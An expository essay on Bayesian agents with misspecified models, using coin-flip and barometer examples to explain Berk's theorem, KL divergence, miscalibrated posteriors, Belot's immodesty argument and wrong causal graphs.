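# Misspecified models in Bayesian agents: learning within a framework and learning which framework to use

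## Bayesian learning and what it takes for granted

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and revises them by a fixed rule as observations come in. Statisticians analyse data this way, economists use the method to describe people and firms, and many philosophers defend it as a standard of rational belief. But the agent can only move probability among hypotheses it already has. If none of them is true, more evidence usually makes the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

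*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), a survey of how economic agents learn with wrong models, gives the example of a coin that lands heads half the time. The agent considers only four values for the chance of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With enough flips, the agent becomes practically certain that the chance is 0.6.

### Bayes' rule

The chance of heads is a parameter, an unknown quantity that the agent estimates from the data. The agent's model is the whole family of hypotheses, including the assumptions they share. Here, those assumptions are that every flip has the same chance of heads, that no flip depends on any other, and that the chance is one of four numbers.

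Before the first flip the agent has a prior, a probability for each hypothesis; say 1/4 each. Every hypothesis also gives some probability to whatever run of flips then occurs, and that probability is the hypothesis's likelihood. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the agent's probabilities after seeing the evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

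The agent multiplies each prior by the likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. After a single head, the four hypotheses, in ascending order, have probabilities 0.12, 0.15, 0.29 and 0.44, so 0.9 is the most probable. A tail on the next flip changes the probabilities to 0.26, 0.29, 0.33 and 0.12, making 0.6 the most probable.

If a hypothesis has prior probability zero, the numerator is zero for every possible *e*, so the posterior is also zero, however many flips the agent observes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* splits the rule into two operations. The first sets the probability of whatever the evidence contradicts to zero, and the second scales up the rest by a common factor, so neither can raise a probability that is already zero.

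Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one, and flips three heads in a row. An agent that gave each coin a 1/3 chance now puts 80% on the two-headed coin. An agent that was certain the stranger had picked a fair coin still gives the two-headed coin zero probability, and would do so even after three hundred heads. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised assigning zero probability only to logical impossibilities, which he called Cromwell's rule. He would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a one-in-a-million chance.

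### Misspecification and the grain of truth

The agent's list does not include the value 0.5. This has the same effect on the agent's beliefs as listing 0.5 with a prior of zero, so *A Bayesian framework for multilevel data under model mis-specification* (2026) counts both as misspecification. The usual definition is slightly narrower. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model correctly specified if some value of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, and misspecified otherwise.

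Most models in use are misspecified. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, writes in his notebook *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) that there are very few situations where we should think our models are correctly specified. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish two causes of misspecification, which are biases the agent is unaware of, such as overconfidence, and deliberate simplifications made because the real environment is too complicated to represent.

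The opposite condition, that the prior gives the true process a probability above zero, is called realizability or a "grain of truth". Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the second term in 1993 in game theory, where the condition is much harder to satisfy. Each player needs a prior over the other players' strategies, but those players choose their strategies based on their own priors, which are partly about the first player. The class of strategies that everyone considers possible therefore has to include the best replies to beliefs about that same class. For decades, only small classes were known to meet this requirement. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct a large class that meets it and contains every computable strategy. A single learner predicting coin flips doesn't face this circularity,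 so one can assume a grain of truth without inconsistency, even if the assumption is false.

When the parameter can take any value in a range, an agent can learn the true value even if its prior gives that exact value zero probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent with a uniform prior over all chances of heads from 0 to 1. The prior probability of an interval is its length, so the exact value 0.5 gets zero. But every interval around 0.5, however narrow, has positive probability, and if the coin is fair, the posterior will concentrate in narrower and narrower ones. Learning fails when the prior gives zero probability to a whole neighbourhood of the truth. Lorraine Schwartz's consistency theorem of 1965, as Esponda and Pouzo summarise it, assumes positive prior probability on every neighbourhood of the true process, together with statistical tests that can tell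 that process from the alternatives. Such a learner doesn't need a strict grain of truth. The agent with four values doesn't meet even this looser condition, since nothing on its list lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

### Why more data does not always help

Even with a fifth hypothesis, 0.5, the agent can be badly wrong for a while. Suppose it starts with 99% on 0.6 and 1% on 0.5. If heads and tails come up equally often, each head-and-tail pair multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 by 0.25/0.24, or about 1.04. The agent reaches even odds after about 225 flips, and after 1,000 it favours 0.5 by about seven million to one. If it had started with one in a million on 0.5, it would have needed about 680 flips to reach even odds, only about three times as many.

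Or suppose the prior is fine, with equal weight on all five values, but the agent has seen only ten flips, six of them heads. It assigns 48% probability to 0.6 and 39% to 0.5. The agent has reasoned correctly, but a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten flips about 38% of the time. More flips would fix the problem.

If 0.5 is removed again, leaving the original four hypotheses, the agent puts about 99.9% probability on 0.6 after 100 flips with 50 heads. A million flips would only move that probability closer to 100%.

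The difference between these cases is visible if one takes logarithms of Bayes' rule for two hypotheses:

$$\log\frac{P(h_1 \mid e)}{P(h_2 \mid e)} = \log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(e_i \mid h_1)}{P(e_i \mid h_2)}$$

The prior enters once, as a constant. The sum has one term for every flip, and if one hypothesis fits better than the other, the sum grows roughly in proportion to *n* and eventually outweighs any finite constant. A larger *n* therefore corrects for both a poor prior and a short run of data. A missing hypothesis has no such equation, so more flips can't raise its odds. Jewson gives the general result that, in models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, whereas more data generally does not reduce misspecification.

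The restriction to finitely many parameters matters because, in richer models, a prior can permanently keep an agent from settling on the true hypothesis, even when the model includes it. Some Bayesians, following work by David Freedman in 1963, therefore require priors that would lead the agent to eventually believe the true hypothesis and keep believing it, wherever that is possible.

The agent cannot tell from its own theory that anything is wrong. Joseph Doob's convergence theorem is the classic reassurance that a Bayesian's beliefs will settle down as data accumulate, and for the coin they settle on the true chance of heads. But, as Esponda and Pouzo point out, the theorem holds with probability one *according to the agent's own prior*. The agent with four hypotheses can validly prove from its own assumptions that it will learn the true chance, even though the proof doesn't cover the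 actual coin, whose chance of heads is not among the four.

### Measuring misfit

All four of the agent's hypotheses are false, but 0.9 is clearly a worse description of a fair coin than 0.6 is. The standard measure of how much worse is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let *Q* be the true process and $Q_\theta$ the hypothesis with parameter value $\theta$, and write *q* and $q_\theta$ for the probabilities they give to an observation *Y*. Then

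$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log \frac{q(Y)}{q_\theta(Y)}\right]$$

This is the average log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the hypothesis, taken over observations generated by the true process. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

For a fair coin and the hypothesis 0.6, a head contributes log(0.5/0.6), about −0.182 in natural logarithms, which is negative because the hypothesis gives heads a higher probability than the true 0.5. A tail contributes log(0.5/0.4), about 0.223. Heads and tails are equally common, so the divergence is the average of the two, about 0.020. The same calculation gives 0.087 for the hypothesis 0.3, 0.144 for 0.25 and 0.511 for 0.9. The agent's beliefs end up at 0.6 because it has the smallest divergence, which makes it the best-fit parameter.

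KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, is asymmetric. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.5 and the hypothesis is 0.9, the divergence is 0.511, but if the two values are swapped, it is 0.368. The hypothesis numerically closest to the truth also does not always fit best. For a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.9, the hypothesis 0.99 is closer than 0.8 but has about four times the divergence (0.144 against 0.037), because it makes tails ten times rarer than they are, and each tail greatly reduces its likelihood.

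The agent can't compute any of these numbers because it doesn't know the truth. But it can estimate the average negative log-likelihood, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the true process, a measure of how unpredictable the process is in itself. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) relies on this equality. For the fair coin, the average is 0.714 under the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.780 under 0.3. Both averages include the same entropy, 0.693, so it cancels when the agent compares them. The agent can therefore learn that 0.6 fits better than 0.3, and by how much, but it cannot work out from these two averages alone how much of the 0.714 comes from the coin's randomness and how much from the error in the hypothesis.

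A Bayesian agent keeps one guarantee even without a grain of truth. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to varying degrees. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The agent's total log loss can never exceed that of any one expert by more than the logarithm of 1 over that expert's prior. With a prior of 1/4 on the hypothesis 0.6, the agent's total loss will never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than 1.39, however many flips it sees. This requires no assumption about the coin, but it only limits the agent's loss relative to the experts on the list. The hypothesis 0.6 itself loses about 0.020 more per flip than the truth would, which adds up to about 204 over ten thousand flips and grows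 without limit.

### M-closed and M-open problems

In terms that José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced in 1994, a problem is M-closed if one of the models under consideration is true and M-open if none of them is. (The M stands for the set of models.) *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) uses this distinction and gives the standard result for the M-closed case: under regularity conditions, Bayesian inference converges on the true model and parameter value as data accumulate.

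Bernardo and Smith's own scheme has a third category, M-complete, for cases where the analyst has a belief about the true process but works with simpler models for convenience. It reserves M-open for cases where the analyst can't write down any such belief. Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, would put protein synthesis in M-complete and predicting the next great novel in M-open, but they concede that reasonable people may classify a given data set differently. On their strict reading, an M-open source follows no probability distribution, so KL divergence is undefined because there is no true distribution to average over. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that proving results about unlimited data requires assuming that some true process exists. The two-way split is enough for the coin, where the truth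 exists but is missing from the list.

The labels originally described the analyst's attitude. In Gutiérrez-Peña's summary (*Model selection as point estimation*, 2022), M-closed corresponds to *believing* that one of the models is true. An agent that applies Bayes' rule to four hypotheses with probabilities summing to 1 has this attitude whether or not the facts justify it. The coin agent reasons as if its M-open problem were M-closed.

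The agent's 99.9% is the correct probability that the coin's chance is 0.6, given that the chance is one of the four values the agent considers. Gutiérrez-Peña reports Bernardo and Smith's view that outside the M-closed case it makes no sense to assign probabilities to models, since a probability for a model is a probability that the model is true. That seems right if the 99.9% is read as an unconditional probability, because the coin cannot be a 0.6 coin. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, makes the general point that a posterior is always conditional on the model, and adds that there is little reason to think any model is true outside rare cases such as computer simulations. The problem is that the agent ignores this condition when it bets or plans.

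### The framework

Adding 0.5 to the list would solve the problem for this agent, and a prior over the whole range from 0 to 1 would solve it for any coin with a fixed chance of heads. That prior would not help with a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The agent would settle on 0.5 and keep giving even odds on each flip, even though each flip can be predicted from the one before. It considers every possible parameter value, but it assumes that flips don't depend on one another. That assumption is part of its framework, which is everything the agent holds fixed while it learns: its variables, its causal structure and its set of models.

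To capture the alternation, the agent needs another model, in which the chance of heads depends on the previous flip. It must then estimate the parameters within each model and choose between the models. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* treats these as separate levels of inference. Bayes' rule can do both. To compare the models, the agent weighs each by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior on its parameters. But the two models are still a fixed set, and neither describes a coin that repeats heads, heads, tails, because the flip after a head can be either heads or tails.

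This raises two questions about any such agent. What does it learn while its framework stays fixed, especially when the framework is wrong? And can it learn the framework itself, or does every attempt rely on a larger framework it has not questioned?

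## How beliefs settle on the best-fitting wrong answer

An agent whose framework stays fixed learns which of its hypotheses has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values as data accumulate. He called this set the asymptotic carrier. It normally contains only the true value when the model is correct, but when the model is wrong it contains the best-fitting value, or several if they tie.

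### Berk's theorem

The proof is short when the list of hypotheses is finite. For the agent with the four hypotheses 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, each head adds log(0.6/0.3), or 0.693, to the log odds of 0.6 against 0.3, and each tail adds log(0.4/0.7), or −0.560.

By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value. The coin generates the flips, so the expectation is the one under the true process, and for a fair coin it is about 0.067. It is also the gap between two KL divergences:

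$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q_{0.6}(Y)}{q_{0.3}(Y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_{0.3}) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_{0.6}) = 0.087 - 0.020$$

The true log probability, log *q*(*Y*), appears in both divergences and cancels.

The log odds therefore grow by about 0.067 per flip, so the odds grow roughly as $e^{0.067n}$. After 100 flips the expected log odds are about 6.7, which corresponds to odds of roughly 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6, though both hypotheses are false. After 1,000 flips the corresponding odds are about 10²⁹ to 1.

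These are expected values, and actual results can differ widely from them after only 100 flips. With 45 heads, the odds are only about 3 to 2 in favor of 0.6, and with 40 heads they are about 350 to 1 in favor of 0.3. If the coin is fair, 0.3 is ahead after 100 flips about 14% of the time. But the expected log odds grow in proportion to *n*, while their standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the chance that 0.3 is ahead after 1,000 flips is below one in 2,000.

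The rate depends on the gap in fit between the hypotheses, not on how well the better one fits. For an agent that considered only 0.9 and 0.99, the gap would be 1.10 per flip. After three heads and three tails, it would favour 0.9 by about 750 to 1. Its confidence in this much worse answer would grow about sixteen times as fast as the first agent's confidence in its own.

### What the proof assumes

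When the parameter can take any value in a range, the agent has infinitely many rivals to eliminate at once. Esponda and Pouzo give a version of the theorem for this case. Let *C* be any closed set of parameter values that contains no best-fit parameter, and let $\rho_C$ be the gap between the smallest KL divergence in *C* and the smallest in the whole model. Then the posterior probability of *C* after *n* observations is at most

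$$L\,e^{-n(\rho_C - o(1))}$$

where *L* is a constant and *o*(1) is a term that shrinks to zero.

The version rests on these conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which gives the law of large numbers.
- The parameter set is closed and bounded, and the likelihood varies continuously with the parameter.
- The ratio between the true probability of an observation and the probability under any hypothesis stays within a bound that has a finite average.
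- The prior density stays above some positive number everywhere.

The second and third conditions make the averages converge uniformly across parameter values, so no value far from the best fit can keep appearing to fit well by chance. The condition on the prior ensures that it puts some probability near the best fit, where the posterior can concentrate.

An agent that assumes a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed violates the bound on ratios. After one head and one tail, both hypotheses have likelihood zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The agent then finds out that something is wrong. Berk's theorem covers agents that get no such warning because each of their hypotheses gives some probability to everything that happens.

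*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) later extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, where convergence needs further conditions. Esponda and Pouzo credit Shalizi with an extension to dependent data in 2009. The independence assumption also excludes an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

Halbert White showed in 1982 that the maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses no prior, converges to the best-fit parameter too. A statistician who chose from the coin agent's list by maximum likelihood would also end up at 0.6.

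"Best-fitting" here means having the highest average log-likelihood, which may not be what the agent would want. Jewson points out that the log loss grows without limit as a hypothesis's probability for an observation approaches zero, so a few outliers can move the best-fit parameter far. Suppose 99% of an instrument's readings scatter around 0 with variance 1, and 1% are recording errors at 100. An agent that assumes a normal distribution with variance 1 and estimates the mean will converge on 1, which is higher than about five in six of the good readings. An agent that assumes a heavier-tailed double-exponential distribution will converge on the median, about 0.01. Both models are wrong, and the agents' estimates will still differ even with unlimited data.

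### When two wrong answers fit equally well

Now let the coin agent consider only 0.25 and 0.75. On a fair coin both have a KL divergence of 0.144, so the gap is zero and the argument for exponential growth no longer applies. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three. If the agent starts at even odds, they are always

$$3^{(\text{heads} - \text{tails})}$$

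The log odds are then a random walk with no drift. Esponda and Pouzo, who trace this kind of example to Berk, show that the agent's probability for 0.25 repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, whatever its prior.

An agent with two equally good hypotheses becomes less likely to be undecided between them as the flips accumulate. A surplus of just five heads gives odds of 243 to 1. The chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other is 62% after 100 flips, 96% after 10,000, and 99.6% after a million.

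The swings also get longer. In about half of all runs of a million flips, the odds never return to even after the halfway point, so the agent holds one opinion for the last half a million flips. It still hasn't converged, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often, but an observer could reasonably conclude that it had.

Learning makes this agent worse at prediction. At the start, with equal weight on 0.25 and 0.75, it gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads, which is the correct probability. Bayes' rule then moves it towards one of the two hypotheses, each of which predicts badly.

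Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave the same way for a long time. If the list is 0.25 and 0.74, the second value fits slightly better, and beliefs eventually settle on it. But the expected log odds take about 7,000 flips to equal one standard deviation of the noise.

A different kind of tie arises when several parameter values make identical predictions. No observation can distinguish between them, and Berk's theorem doesn't determine how the agent's belief will divide among them. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, gives the example of a worker with an unsuccessful career who is trying to learn her ability *q* and her circumstances *c*, both between 0 and 1. She observes two noisy measures of performance, with means *q*(*c* − *d*) and *q*(*q* − *c*), where *d* is a known constant between 0 and 1. The true means are both zero, which she can explain either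 by a lack of ability (*q* = 0, with any *c*) or by circumstances that exactly cancel her ability (*q* = *c* = *d*).

Both explanations fit perfectly, but the worker comes to believe that she has no ability, because that explanation requires only one parameter to take a particular value, while the other requires two. As data accumulate, only parameter values very close to a perfect fit keep a good likelihood. The region of such values around the line *q* = 0 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the region around the single point shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The odds for "no ability" therefore grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, for any smooth prior that is positive everywhere. Jin proves the general result, in which the local learning coefficient measures how fast each region shrinks, and the posterior settles where the coefficient is smallest. The worker's model is correctly specified,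 so an agent can become certain of one explanation among several that the data cannot separate, even without misspecification.

### Why the stated uncertainty is also wrong

Sometimes the best-fit parameter is what the agent wants to know. If an agent correctly assumes that its measurements follow a normal distribution but wrongly assumes that their variance is 1, its estimate of the mean still converges on the true mean. As it learns, though, it is either too confident in that estimate or not confident enough.

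The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, in large samples, the posterior for a correct, smooth model with finitely many parameters is approximately a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its width matches how much that estimate would vary from sample to sample. A 95% credible interval, meaning an interval with 95% posterior probability, therefore contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

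Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that in a wrong model the posterior is still approximately normal and has the right centre, but generally has the wrong width. For a single parameter, two quantities matter. Let *V* be the curvature of the KL divergence at the best-fit parameter, which says how quickly the fit worsens on either side. Let *J* be the variance, under the true process, of the slope of one observation's log-likelihood at that same point. Then

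$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{actual variance of the estimate} \approx \frac{J}{nV^2}$$

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich variance because, with several parameters, the matrix *J* stands between two copies of the inverse of *V*. The two variances agree when the model is correct, since *J* then equals *V*, but they can differ when the model is wrong.

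Kleijn and van der Vaart's example is the agent that assumes variance 1. Suppose the true variance is 4, the agent has 100 observations, and its prior is nearly flat, so *V* is 1 and *J* is 4. The agent calculates a standard deviation of 0.1 for the mean and reports a 95% interval of 0.196 on either side of its estimate. The estimate's actual standard deviation is 0.2, so the interval contains the best-fit value, which is also the true mean, only about 67% of the time. If the agent bet that each interval contains this value at the odds it considers fair, staking 19 units to win 1, it would lose about 5.5 units per bet on average.

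More observations don't improve coverage, because both standard deviations shrink with the square root of *n* and their ratio stays at two. Coverage is 67% with a hundred observations or a million. If the true variance were 100, coverage would be about 16%. If it were 1/4, the agent would be too cautious, and its intervals would almost always contain the mean.

The agent cannot detect its error from within its model. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) derives the posterior for exactly this model, and its variance is 1/(*n* + 1/*τ*²), where *n* is the number of observations and *τ*² is the variance of the prior. This variance doesn't depend on the observed values, so the agent will be equally sure of the mean whether the readings scatter widely or nearly coincide.

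Treating dependent data as independent has a similar effect. If an agent receives four copies of every reading and counts them as four separate readings, it also reports half the correct standard deviation, and its 95% intervals cover the true value about 67% of the time. Reducing the weight of the likelihood with a learning rate below 1 would widen the intervals in both cases.

### Certain in advance of success

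Each of these agents applies Bayes' rule correctly, and its beliefs are consistent with one another, including its beliefs about what it will believe later.

A Bayesian agent expects its probability for a hypothesis to be, on average, the same tomorrow as today. If it expected a rise, it would have reason to raise the probability now. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and Doob proved that a martingale confined between fixed limits, as a probability is between 0 and 1, converges with probability 1. When enough data would in principle distinguish the hypotheses, the agent is therefore certain in advance that its beliefs will converge to the truth. But that certainty is relative to the agent's own prior, which doesn't correctly describe the coin.

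For the agent that considers only 0.25 and 0.75, one can calculate how badly the two come apart. Suppose heads are ahead by five, so that the agent is 99.6% sure of 0.75. How likely does it think it is that it will ever return to even odds? Call this chance *r*. By the agent's lights its belief will either fall back to 50% at some point or go on to 100%, and the average must equal its present belief:

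$$0.996 = 0.5\,r + 1\,(1 - r)$$

So *r*, the chance of each reversal under the agent's assumptions, is about 0.8%. The real chance is 100%, and the agent experiences infinitely many reversals.

The number of reversals also has no effect on the agent's beliefs, because its posterior depends only on how many heads and tails it has seen. Whenever the totals are equal, the posterior returns to the prior. After the fortieth reversal, the agent is still as confident as it was at the start that its beliefs will soon settle permanently.

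According to Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability*, the convergence theorems show that anyone committed to probabilistic coherence cannot also be a sceptic about learning from experience, because the commitment implies an expectation of success. She quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who argued in 1984 that it makes no sense for such an agent to ask why the real situation shouldn't belong to the exceptional set of probability zero. The probability is the agent's own degree of belief, so the agent already believes that it doesn't. This is a fair account of internal consistency, but it gives an outside observer no reason to share the agent's confidence.

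### Belot's charge of immodesty

The coin agents' certainty of success is mistaken because the truth is not on their lists. The philosopher Gordon Belot argues that such certainty is objectionable even when an agent leaves nothing out. In Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, whose title uses an old word for pride, an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. It must judge whether the sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats some finite string for ever. The agent's prior covers all infinite sequences and gives positive probability to every finite beginning. The agent succeeds if, from some point on, it always gives "periodic" at least 50% when that is true and less than 50% when it is false. The argument runs as follows:

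1. Every Bayesian prior gives probability 1 to eventual success.
2. For every prior there are infinitely many sequences on which the agent will fail.
3. If the prior is open-minded, failure is typical: the sequences on which the agent succeeds form a negligibly small set.
4. Someone who knows this may reasonably think that there is some chance of failing.
5. Bayesianism forbids that thought, and so requires an unreasonable certainty.

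The first premise is a Doob-style convergence theorem. The second uses the notion of an open-minded prior. A prior is open-minded if, after any finite amount of data, some continuation would raise the probability of "periodic" to at least 50% and another would push it below. If a prior isn't open-minded, some finite string fixes its verdict for good, and since every finite string begins both periodic and non-periodic sequences, that verdict will be wrong for some of them. With an open-minded prior, an adversary can keep the agent from ever settling by showing it a repeating pattern until the probability reaches 50%, then irregular digits until it drops below, then repeating everything shown so far until it rises again, and so on.

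The third premise relies on topology. A set of sequences is "nowhere dense" if any finite string has an extension after which no continuation belongs to the set. A "meagre" set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and topologists treat it as negligible. For any number *k*, any finite string can be extended to make an open-minded agent change its verdict at least *k* times, so the sequences that produce fewer than *k* changes are nowhere dense. The sequences on which the agent settles are the union of these sets over all *k*, so they are meagre.

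Belot accepts that the problem is hard for everyone, since the same results hold for any method of guessing from finite strings. In his view, though, only Bayesians must assign probability zero to their own failure. They also can't fix the problem by changing the prior. They can adjust it to succeed on a countable set of sequences where it previously failed, but the adjusted prior will fail on infinitely many others.

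Several replies reject the step from topology to probability. Zaffora Blando quotes Simon Huttegger's argument that topology is about closeness and probability is about rational belief, and that no general principle connects them in the way Belot requires. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, 2018) goes further and calls the topological standard self-defeating, because it demands extreme prior opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. For example, a fair coin produces, with probability 1, a sequence in which the frequency of heads tends to one half, but the set of such sequences is meagre. An agent that treated meagre sets as improbable would have to doubt that a fair coin's frequency of heads settles at one half.

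This seems decisive against using topology to *set* probabilities. But Belot only wants an agent to be allowed some doubt about its success, and the second premise gives a reason for that doubt without any topology.

Another possible reply is that rationality forbids open-minded priors. Belot's counterexample is a scientist with a second-by-second record of which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet's centre. She may suspect that the motion is chaotic but allow that it may have some very long period. It would be odd if rationality required her to expect some finite record to settle whether the motion is periodic, whatever came later. Belot also offers a variant that doesn't need open-mindedness, in which forecasters announce a daily chance of snow. Each is certain that their forecasts will match the observed frequencies in the long run, but for each of them the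 match fails on a topologically typical sequence.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, rejects the first premise. The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians require this only for finite lists. Without the stronger rule, the theorems no longer force an agent to be certain that it will converge to the truth, and it can coherently expect not to. But Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, examine Elga's proposal and a similar later one and find that the supposedly modest agents can have "deceptive" beliefs, which converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. They deny that this is modesty.

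Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that Belot's worry largely disappears if one considers arbitrarily large but finite numbers of observations, since one cannot tell from a finite record whether a sequence is periodic. Zaffora Blando keeps the infinite setting and asks which questions lead to failure. A prior that gives positive probability to every finite beginning leads to the truth on every sequence if finite data can answer the question, or if the agent is estimating a quantity, such as a temperature, that more digits determine ever more precisely. Sufficiently complex classes of questions include some on which failure is typical. Belot's charge therefore applies to questions about the infinite future of a sequence, and much less to ordinary measurement.

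The agent with four hypotheses about a fair coin fails on every sequence in which the frequency of heads tends to one half. The coin produces such a sequence with probability 1, so we can call the failure typical without appealing to topology. Giving up countable additivity would not help, because the agent's hypotheses would still exclude 0.5. Considering only finite data would not help either, since a hundred flips are usually enough to mislead the agent.

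## When the causal structure is wrong

The coin agents settled on hypotheses that predict the flips badly. An agent with the wrong causal structure can settle on a hypothesis that predicts its observations perfectly and still be wrong about what will happen when it acts. Ordinary learning doesn't change the causal structure, because it is part of the agent's framework.

### Causal graphs

Researchers usually represent causal structure with a directed acyclic graph, a tool that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. Each node is a variable. An arrow from *X* to *Y* makes *X* a parent of *Y*, and means that changing *X* from outside may change *Y* while everything else stays fixed. The arrows never form a loop. The graph splits the joint probability of all the variables into one factor for each:

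$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A graph is therefore a model, and the conditional probabilities on the right are its parameters.

Low air pressure brings storms and also moves a barometer's needle to "low", so the causal graph is needle ← pressure → storm. Someone who sees the needle at "high" learns that the pressure is probably high and should expect fewer storms, but someone who opens the case and holds the needle there learns nothing about the pressure. Pearl writes *P*(storm | needle = high) for the chance of a storm after observing a high reading, and *P*(storm | do(needle = high)) for the chance after setting the needle to "high". To calculate the effect of an intervention, one deletes every arrow into the variable being set, fixes its value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For the barometer, this removes the needle's only link to the weather,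 so storms continue at their usual rate.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a review of research on causal beliefs, treats natural experiments as the same operation. Joshua Angrist's 1990 study of military service used a draft lottery. The lottery cut the arrow from social background to service, so he could estimate the effect of service itself.

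### Graphs that fit the same observations

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they can produce exactly the same joint distributions. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that this is true if and only if the graphs link the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same v-colliders. A v-collider is a variable with two parents that have no arrow between them.

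Any two of the chain *X* → *Y* → *Z*, the reversed chain *X* ← *Y* ← *Z* and the fork *X* ← *Y* → *Z* pass this test, because in each of them *X* carries no further information about *Z* once *Y* is known. In the collider *X* → *Y* ← *Z*, however, *X* and *Z* are independent until one learns *Y*. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a university that admits students for their ability or for their parents' donations. Even if ability and wealth are unrelated in the population, a rich student at that university is probably less able than a poor one.

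Passive data can therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, but can't distinguish those three from one another. Equivalent graphs fit equally well at their best parameter values, so the log odds between them have no systematic drift, and even with unlimited data the agent's preference among them depends on its priors. With only two variables, *X* → *Y* and *Y* → *X* are always equivalent. The agent can sometimes distinguish equivalent graphs by making extra assumptions, for example about how noise enters the relationship, but its conclusion is then only as reliable as those assumptions.

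Equivalent graphs can still imply different predictions about interventions. People seem to understand this, at least in simple cases. In an experiment by York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman, which Ambuehl and colleagues review, participants considered an action and a second variable under two equivalent graphs. They drew the same conclusion about the second variable under both graphs when they learned only that the action had occurred. But when someone had chosen or forced the action, they thought the second variable was more likely under the graph in which the action caused it, as the rule for interventions requires.

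### An agent that trusts the needle

Suppose a barometer reads low on 30% of days, and storms follow 80% of low readings and 10% of high ones. Out of 100 days, 24 have a low reading and a storm, and 7 have a high reading and a storm, so storms occur on 31% of days. An agent records readings and storms but has no variable for air pressure, and it believes that low readings cause storms.

The agent's graph, needle → storm, can represent these frequencies exactly. With enough data, the model's KL divergence from the true distribution of readings and storms shrinks to zero, and no daily forecast based on the needle alone could be better than the agent's. But the agent also expects holding the needle high to reduce storms from 31% of days to 10%, and when it tries this, storms still occur on 31% of days.

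The agent could learn from this failure that the needle doesn't cause storms. But suppose it keeps its graph and only updates the parameters. No arrow enters the needle in its graph, so the graph implies that observing a high reading and setting one have the same consequences. The agent therefore pools the forced days with the natural high days. If it has equally many of each, its estimate of the chance of a storm at a high reading becomes 20.5%, the average of 10% and 31%.

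| Situation | Actual chance of a storm | Agent's forecast before intervening | Agent's forecast after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle low by itself | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Needle high by itself | 10% | 10% | 20.5% |
| Needle held high | 31% | 10% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary day, before any reading | 31% | 31% | 38% |

The new estimate is wrong for both kinds of high reading. The structural error has distorted a parameter, so the agent now also makes bad forecasts on ordinary days, when its forecasts used to be right. It still thinks the intervention works, since it expects storms on 38% of days if it leaves the needle alone and 20.5% if it holds the needle high.

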